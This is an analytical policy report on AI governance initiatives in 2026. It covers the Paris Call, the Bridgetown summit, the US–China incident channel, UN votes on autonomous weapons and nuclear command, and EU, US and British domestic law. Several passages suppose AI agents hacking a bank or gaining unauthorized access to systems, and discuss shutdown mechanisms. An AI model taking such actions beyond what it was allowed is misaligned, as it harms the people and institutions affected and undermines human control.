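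Developers also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation, and to develop ways of shutting a model down when necessary. The last commitment resembles the Global Call's proposed red line on systems that people cannot shut down, but it does not bar a company from releasing a model while still developing the shutdown mechanism.

The Élysée's announcement included no penalties and no timetable, according to Libnanews. Without a timetable, nobody can say that a signatory of the Paris Call is late. The companies' voluntary commitments in Seoul did have a deadline, which seems to have had some effect.

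### Who signed in Paris and who only attended

Published lists of the Call's first signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report on an announcement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, and four civil-society groups, including SaferAI and the French think tank Ifri. The Dutch government's copy of the text lists nine governments, including the United Kingdom, and nine companies.

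Attendance at the meeting may explain the difference between the lists. Besides France, Arab48 lists the leaders of eight countries as participants: the other five on the Canadian list, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. That makes nine governments, so the longer list may include some that took part without signing, or some may have signed slightly later. Britain's signature is therefore less certain than Canada's or Finland's, and so is the support it gives to Britain's explanation for refusing to sign the Paris statement in 2025.

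Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. A government with that view might attend a meeting on a common framework but hesitate to sign the result. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, also took part, but the United States is not on the Canadian list. Arab48 noted that the EU had no official representative at the meeting, though von der Leyen had signed the September statement.

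Of the six states on the Canadian list, only France had not already endorsed the Finland–Norway statement. The Call therefore did more at first to bring in companies than governments. The ten companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

Two weeks later, the number of states had roughly tripled. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers, while Macron, in a message reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. One more state and one more company may have joined between the two counts. Macron may also have counted leaders rather than countries, which gives a higher number when a country has two signatories, as Finland did in September.

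### Britain's plans for the G20

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced at the Paris meeting that Britain would put AI at the forefront of its 2027 G20 presidency. According to Libnanews, he offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wanted to advance international standards. His government also linked cooperation on risk to the benefits it expects from AI, such as new treatments for cancer and dementia.

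Støre had asked for something similar in September. He thought the UN had broad scope to act, while the G7 and the G20 could be more focused places to move the discussion forward. Britain did not sign in September, but it has been working with him. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 12 November, the two countries' AI ministers "committed to explore" closer cooperation between their AI institutes on testing and evaluation. They also planned to look at shared computing infrastructure and at developing AI for their armed forces, so the statement is as much about developing and using AI as about controlling it.

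The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, none of which was on the September list. Five other G20 countries were on it at the launch (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), along with the European Commission. A British text would therefore reach several governments whose consent matters, but G20 leaders adopt their declarations by consensus, and Russia and the United States want to keep control of AI at the national level. Britain could probably get these governments to endorse exchanges on testing and incidents, but would have much more trouble getting them to agree to an institution or a threshold.

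### The Bridgetown summit

On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Guterres asked governments to draw up within a year a shared framework for managing AI risks, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The framework was to have "independent and credible oversight". At the closing press conference, he described the call from Bridgetown more modestly, as one for states "to begin discussions" on a framework.

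Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own systems to assess and manage risk, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* reports that Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, but said in his opening speech that he did not assume a one-size-fits-all model.

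A framework like this would mostly help countries that now have little ability to respond to an incident. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, a Romanian report, cites UN figures of about 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income countries. Common terms and tests would let a government with few experts rely on an evaluation done elsewhere, but they would not stop a developer from releasing a model that did badly in it.

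Barbados, as co-host, is the only government known to have formally backed the proposal. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the closing document as a political appeal by the hosts, says it is unclear who will officially join, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. They expected ministers from Norway and Finland, a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts, but attending does not amount to support. Guterres also proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but the document names no donors.

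Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not yet chosen his successor. He said he would advise that person to make AI a priority. Meeting his one-year target for a framework therefore depends on his successor and the member states. The member states have not accepted the target, so they would not be breaking a promise if the year passed without a framework.

The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, was more concrete than the joint appeal. She said that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government needed an emergency switch for the systems it bought, which she wanted to make a condition of purchase. Unlike most proposals in the four initiatives, this purchase condition does not require another government's consent, but it does require a company willing to sell on those terms to a country with fewer than 300,000 people.

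### The US–China channel and dialogue

According to the Los Angeles Times, American officials had already tried to discuss runaway AI with Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese side treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally regards any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

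The new dialogue began in September 2026 as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. A few days later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

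The US and Chinese governments each published their own version of the agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical. The White House used Trump's term, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese State Council used "AI". Both versions provide for an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither version defines an incident or requires either country to report one.

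On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to use the next stage of their dialogue to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He presented the dialogue as a way to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

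Analysts whom VOA interviewed differed on what would trigger an alert, which shows how much work remains. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the American platform that the agents attacked had been Chinese, the attack would have called for an alert by Triolo's standard but possibly not by Chan's.

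Triolo also argued that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, so that it would have warnings to pass on. If he is right, a channel between two governments could lead to a very mild but binding limit on domestic developers. The channel would then matter more than its modest text suggests, because the reporting rule would apply to the companies that build most of the leading models.

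Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed, more specifically, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. It is weaker evidence than the 2024 agreement on nuclear command because it is unwritten and was described by only one side.

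At the same summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", much as he had in his UN speech in September. A channel between two governments is compatible with that position. The administration also prefers a voluntary accord with American companies over domestic regulation.

Trade disputes could easily disrupt the talks. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected. The same subject derailed the talks in 2024. The current dialogue is also part of the trade negotiations, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, reported that the governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

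### How the four initiatives compare

| | Finland–Norway statement | Paris Call | Bridgetown proposal | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Safety protocols; shared incident reports | Known risks, test results and incident alerts | Lessons from serious incidents | Alerts between two governments |
| Testing | Before release, with independent evaluators | Independent, under a common framework | Comparable assessments | Exchange of methods expected |
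| Thresholds | States would meet when a model crossed one; levels undefined | None announced | None announced | Level for an alert undefined |
| Prohibition | None | None announced | None | None in writing |
| Enforcement | None; institution to be explored | No penalties or timetable announced | Independent oversight proposed | None announced |
| United States | Not at launch | Attended; not on first list | Diplomat expected | Yes |
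| China | Not at launch | Not reported as attending | Experts expected | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Not at launch | Attended; on one list of signatories | Not reported | No |

All four initiatives include some way of sharing information about serious incidents and encourage governments to learn from one another's testing. These are the only measures that the middle powers (countries with diplomatic or economic weight but no AI industry on the American or Chinese scale), the UN's leadership and the two superpowers have all supported. Incident reporting may appeal to everyone because governments want to hear about attacks whether they expect AI to cause a catastrophe or only minor harm.

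Thresholds have much less support. The September signatories proposed them, but they do not appear in the published accounts of the Paris Call or the Bridgetown proposal. The governments of the United States and China have not joined the initiatives with the most detailed demands on developers. The only initiative that includes both governments places almost no demands on developers so far.

### Whether middle powers are building a limit step by step

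The autumn's agreements can be read as middle powers building a limit on AI in stages. In September they asked companies to test their models, and in November some of them committed to a common framework for testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The number of states backing each step grew quickly. Norway has also announced that frontier AI safety will be its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). Britain intends to raise the subject at the G20.

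The evidence for this reading is mixed. If it were right, later texts should keep the strongest parts of earlier ones and add to them. The Paris Call turned requests to companies into commitments by companies, which is an advance, and added publication of test results and ways to shut models down. But the institution and the thresholds, the parts of the September statement closest to a limit, did not reappear, just as Seoul's plan for thresholds had disappeared before. Guterres called for independent oversight, yet his envoy assured governments that the framework would not regulate anything.

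Two months is too soon to conclude that the September proposal has failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it at the UN. The autumn's agreements support a narrower version of the reading, that some middle powers are building a system of testing and reporting. This system could later support a threshold, because governments cannot act on a dangerous capability until somebody has measured it. It could also become a substitute for a threshold if governments are content to publish the measurements.

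### Whether they regulate what they do not control

A less flattering reading is that governments find it easy to propose rules for other countries' companies. Most of the September signatories have no frontier developer, so they would give up little if the proposals became law. Their support is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a limit on themselves. The US and Chinese governments, which have the most to lose, have agreed only to talk and to send each other warnings.

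This reading fits the September statement better than the Paris Call. Canada and France signed the Call alongside their own AI companies, Cohere and Mistral, and so accepted voluntary duties for an industry they are trying to build. The reading also leaves out the American signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, which can keep their promises whether or not the US government approves. Rivals such as Google or Meta are likewise free to ignore the Call.

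Countries without a frontier developer also control access to customers, which developers want. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to enter markets, and Mottley's condition of purchase applies the same idea on a smaller scale. A coalition of 17 or 18 states would be harder for a company to abandon than Barbados alone. But France could hardly close its market alone, because the EU makes most of the rules for products sold there, and the EU had no official representative at the Paris meeting.

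Restricting access would also be stronger evidence of a government's commitment than signing, because it would deprive the country's own companies and citizens of a leading model and probably anger Washington. No signatory of the Paris Call has yet announced that it will refuse a model whose developer does not join.

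## Specific prohibitions and domestic law as a check on diplomatic language

None of the joint texts of autumn 2026 contains a ban, but governments have had to take positions on specific bans elsewhere. They have argued for more than a decade about weapons that choose their own targets, and in 2025 they voted on AI in nuclear command. Some have also banned certain uses of AI in domestic law. Their responses to specific bans are usually better evidence of how they view limits on AI than their signatures on general declarations.

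### What a ban on autonomous weapons would cover

Lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in this sense if its operator decides what to attack, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

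The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. According to *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*, a report in the Mexican newspaper *Excélsior*, the bans would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict or control, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. The second ban is unusually concrete for an AI red line, although negotiators would have to decide how it applied to vehicles with people inside.

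In August 2026 António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed their 2023 appeal on autonomous weapons. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*. Like the ICRC, they asked for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

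A government that opposes a new treaty can argue that autonomous weapons are already subject to law. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirmed this. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. The ICRC answers that a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do will have difficulty complying with these rules.

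### Four years of votes

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. The General Assembly decides by majority, and since 2023 supporters of new rules have used it to show how many governments agree with them. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and is open to all members, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

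| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | What the text asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General |
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | The same |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Finished elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations" |
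| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The same |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on an instrument |

Support in the First Committee rose from 156 votes, the figure in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), to 163 in October 2026. The 164 votes of December 2025 were cast in a different body, so the lower October total does not show a fall in support.

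Support stayed about the same over the whole period while the request became more demanding. If many of the yes votes had come from governments that only wanted to look concerned, some of them should have stopped voting yes as the text moved from a report towards negotiations. However, a government that privately prefers no treaty can vote yes in New York and rely on Russia or the United States to block one in Geneva. The 163 votes are therefore good evidence that opposing a ban has become embarrassing, but weaker evidence that 163 governments would ratify one.

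The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the six opponents in December 2025. All but Burundi voted no again in October 2026. Russia had opposed the idea from the start, and its delegate announced a vote against the first resolution in 2023, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the meeting.

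The United States has changed its vote, but its position has changed less than the votes alone suggest. It supported the first resolution in committee, according to a German newspaper report at the time, nd's *Große Mehrheit gegen Kampfroboter*. In 2024 it neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. But that text contained no mandate for treaty negotiations because a few states, "notably the United States", had vigorously resisted one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The Biden administration was willing to discuss autonomous weapons at the UN but not to negotiate a treaty there. The Trump administration has voted against even the discussion.

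China abstained in both 2025 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French think tank Ifri told Excélsior that China maintains a calculated ambiguity, saying it favours a binding instrument "when conditions have matured". In September 2026 China's ambassador asked the Security Council for a global system of AI governance as soon as possible. Five weeks later, when governments voted on negotiating one particular limit, China did not support it. This is some of the best evidence that China's general appeals for AI governance are a poor guide to which limits it would accept.

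Poland is a smaller example of the same gap. Its president suggested in September 2025 that the Security Council take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, but in December his government abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons. Poland was also leaving the landmine treaty at the time, so it was probably reluctant to give up any weapon it might need against Russia.

### What the Geneva conference decided

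Members of the weapons convention met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference, held every few years. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a group of government experts preparing for the conference reached consensus on a text in September, and the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, called it an important step. The text set out elements of a possible agreement but left open whether that agreement would be binding.

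Governments disagreed about what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. The United States had suggested in early October that governments take five years to write a non-binding instrument, but the ICRC and campaigners wanted the work done in one year.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. Some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, so governments settled on "develop". An Associated Press story, Alabama Public Radio's *Nations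 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), gives the verb as "elaborate". Both verbs probably translate the same word, since the Swiss report was in French.

The talks have been extended, and the experts, who had been collecting elements of an instrument, are now supposed to write one. Headlines about the extension leave out this change, and those about a coming "pact" overstate the outcome, because the result may be a set of guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but accepted that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres and Spoljaric had asked in 2023 for a treaty by 2026, and that goal has failed.

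The convention works by consensus, so its decisions mainly show what its most reluctant members will accept. The United States had wanted five years of work on a non-binding instrument, but it accepted two years and a mandate that leaves a binding protocol possible. Neither the United States nor Russia blocked the experts from drafting, but this is a small concession because both can refuse the draft in 2028.

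Supporters could also negotiate in a forum without a consensus rule, as the governments behind the landmine treaty did. They would bind their own armies first and annoy the military powers, so starting such talks would show much more commitment than another vote in New York. If most of the 163 are still waiting for Russia and the United States in 2028, their yes votes will look like weaker evidence of commitment than they do now.

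### AI in nuclear command

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This covered only the decision itself, and left both countries free to use AI to watch for missile launches, sort intelligence or pass on messages. People often wrongly describe it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether.

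A year later the General Assembly voted on a broader resolution. It "demands" human control and oversight over the "command, control and communications systems" of nuclear weapons until all such weapons have been eliminated, as reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The First Committee approved the resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to nine, again with 44 abstentions.

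Six of the nine opponents were nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against the text, but the UN's account does not list the governments that abstained.

The Assembly voted the same day on autonomous weapons and on a resolution about military AI in general, which set up informal exchanges between governments in Geneva. Comparing the three votes helps separate objections to UN involvement from objections to one particular limit.

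| Permanent member | AI in nuclear command | Autonomous weapons | Military AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | Against | Against | Against |
| France | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| United Kingdom | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| China | For, abstained or absent | Abstained | For or absent |

France and Britain opposed only the resolution that concerned their own nuclear arsenals. In October 2026 France joined about 50 countries in calling it "urgent" to establish human control over the use of force. The United States and Russia voted against all three resolutions, including one that asked for little more than discussion. Together with the American objection to the UN's Scientific Panel two months later, the American votes suggest that Washington was rejecting the UN as a forum at least as much as the limits.

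### How a state can accept a principle and oppose the resolution

The American vote on nuclear command seems to contradict the Lima statement. The American, British and French votes also seem to contradict a paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which all three governments promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The UN's account of the 2025 vote doesn't give their reasons, so the most likely explanations have to come from comparing the texts.

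The resolution covers much more than the decision to launch. A government could intend to leave that decision to its president and still want AI to analyse radar data or manage communications without a person overseeing each step. India made a similar distinction in October 2026, when its delegate said that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons and that AI in command and control "raises real questions", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

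The narrower promise is easier to keep but offers less protection. If software detects an attack, estimates how certain the detection is and recommends a response, a president with ten minutes to decide may have little choice but to approve. Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), said that AI was entering early warning and reconnaissance and that it was "quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control" (ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)). If the nuclear powers were objecting to the resolution's scope, they raised a serious problem, because a strict reading could rule out useful systems while a loose one could reduce human control to a formality.

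A government may also object to who would interpret the promise. If it promises "human control" in its own statement, it can define the term itself and change the definition without telling anyone. But other governments could quote a General Assembly resolution and ask for proof of compliance, which a nuclear power would be reluctant to give. The resolution's reference to the elimination of nuclear weapons is a less convincing reason to vote no, because the phrase is routine in UN disarmament texts.

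In the terms used in the literature on norms, these are disputes about how to apply a rule, not whether to have one. A no vote therefore does not show that a government would let a machine launch its missiles. But a promise is a weak limit if only the government that made it may interpret it, and a government that secretly wanted more automation would have voted the same way.

The major powers seem comfortable with human control as a principle when they can choose the wording, the forum and the degree of scrutiny. Geiss said that all five permanent members had helped fund UNIDIR's new centre on AI and peace, which is writing voluntary guidelines for industry. In the same week that the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva, its treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI.

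### The EU's bans and its postponed duties

The European Union has turned more red lines into law than any other government or bloc covered here. Article 5 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has forbidden several uses of AI since February 2025. Nobody may use AI for social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures online. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. UNESCO's members also condemned social scoring in 2021, but they set no penalties.

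These red lines restrict how AI is used, and several have exceptions. For example, police may use live facial recognition in public places to search for certain victims or to prevent a terrorist attack. The Act also does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European government can therefore obey it while using AI in weapons or nuclear command.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to ban the use of AI to create intimate images and child sexual abuse material, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. The first of these duties had been due to apply from August 2026.

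The new bans carried little political risk for legislators, since hardly any company will publicly defend abuse imagery. The postponed duties would have required many ordinary businesses to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The EU was willing to add narrow prohibitions while it delayed broader and more expensive limits, so neither the bans nor the delays alone show whether European limits were gaining ground in 2026.

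The EU's diplomacy is a poor guide to its law. It endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not contain the word "risk", a year after its own prohibitions took effect. On 25 November 2026 it objected, like the United States, to a draft UN resolution on AI governance, which concerned the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI in development. A General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). EU law restricts companies far more than American federal law does, a difference that their shared objection to the draft does not reflect.

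### The White House accord

American domestic policy has been closer to the country's diplomacy. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

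At the UN a week before, Trump had rejected international control of AI, and his science adviser had argued for building national expertise first. So far, his administration has mainly left the companies to control themselves with help from an auditor, so it appears to oppose binding limits on frontier developers, whether from the UN or from Washington.

The Trump administration accepts some bans on the use of AI. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish people's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI. The EU's latest prohibitions deal with much the same harm. This suggests that even governments with opposite views of AI regulation can agree on a red line on how AI is used if the victims are easy to identify and the industry loses little.

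Not every American lawmaker shares the federal government's position. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The bill imposes duties related to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". Several of the companies that signed the accord are based in California, so they already face binding limits of a kind the administration rejects abroad.

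### Britain's missing law on frontier AI

Britain has asked for more in AI diplomacy than it requires in domestic law. In July 2024 its government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, and a minister repeated the ambition a year later. But the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

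This record weakens the official explanation for Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement. If the government found the statement too vague about national security, it could have shown what it wanted by writing a precise rule into British law, and it has had almost two years to do so. The AI Security Institute's tests depend on developers' cooperation, and no law on frontier AI requires a company to hold back a model that does badly.

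British ministers may have been sincere even though they did not pass the law. They may have feared that developers would leave or that the United States would retaliate in trade talks, and the country changed prime minister in 2026. These are reasons to doubt that Britain would accept a costly limit soon, but they don't show that ministers think no limit is needed. The government supported common evaluations of models by signing the Paris Call, but a law giving its own institute the right to carry out such evaluations would be a much stronger signal.

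### Countries that regulate models built elsewhere

The study of middle powers compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. It covered four areas: assessment of serious risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions, and reporting of incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had rules or plans in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as strategies, guidance and unpassed bills.

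Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only five had more than one in each. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. A data protection law, for instance, may cover a chatbot, but its drafters were not thinking about a model that could help make a weapon.

The researchers conclude that these governments "converge on form, but diverge on force", which is also a fair description of the summit declarations. Their study is a working paper, and one of its five authors is affiliated with The Future Society, a co-organiser of the Global Call. But the finding that governments rarely prohibit dangerous capabilities is not favourable to that campaign.

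In September 2026, the leaders who endorsed the Finland–Norway statement asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release. Two months earlier, the EU was the only one of the study's twenty jurisdictions that required developers to evaluate their models. Most governments that want such tests have therefore asked companies for something their own laws do not require. Kenya, which endorsed the statement, may become an exception. Kenya and Nigeria, which was not among the first signatories, are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in the study.

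Law in these countries is weak partly because a government cannot license or tax a company that has no presence on its territory. But the EU has no frontier developer and still imposes duties on companies as a condition of selling there. Larger middle powers could do the same, so their lack of binding rules is at least some evidence that they are not yet willing to risk losing access to models or investment.

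### Where the comparison can mislead

Unlike most other proposed limits on AI, which would restrict companies, a ban on autonomous weapons would restrict a government's own army, at a time when its neighbours may be arming. Ukraine, which is short of soldiers, is trying to put more armed robots on the battlefield. A government in that position could refuse a weapons ban and still welcome strict tests for commercial models. Mexico's support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is also weak evidence of what it would do if a limit on model capabilities threatened one of its own industries.

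Delays in domestic law can also have more than one explanation. The European Commission justified postponing the high-risk duties by pointing out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, but companies had also lobbied for more time. Either could explain the delay, so a better test is whether legislators set a date. The EU fixed new dates, which makes a second postponement visible and somewhat embarrassing. Britain has set no date for its frontier law, so it can delay indefinitely without missing a deadline.

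A government can regulate AI strictly at home without supporting international limits. China already regulates its AI companies, yet it abstained on negotiations over autonomous weapons. Russia told the Security Council that humans must control AI but that each state should decide how. A government can value domestic rules because it can change them whenever it likes, a freedom that an international ban would take away.
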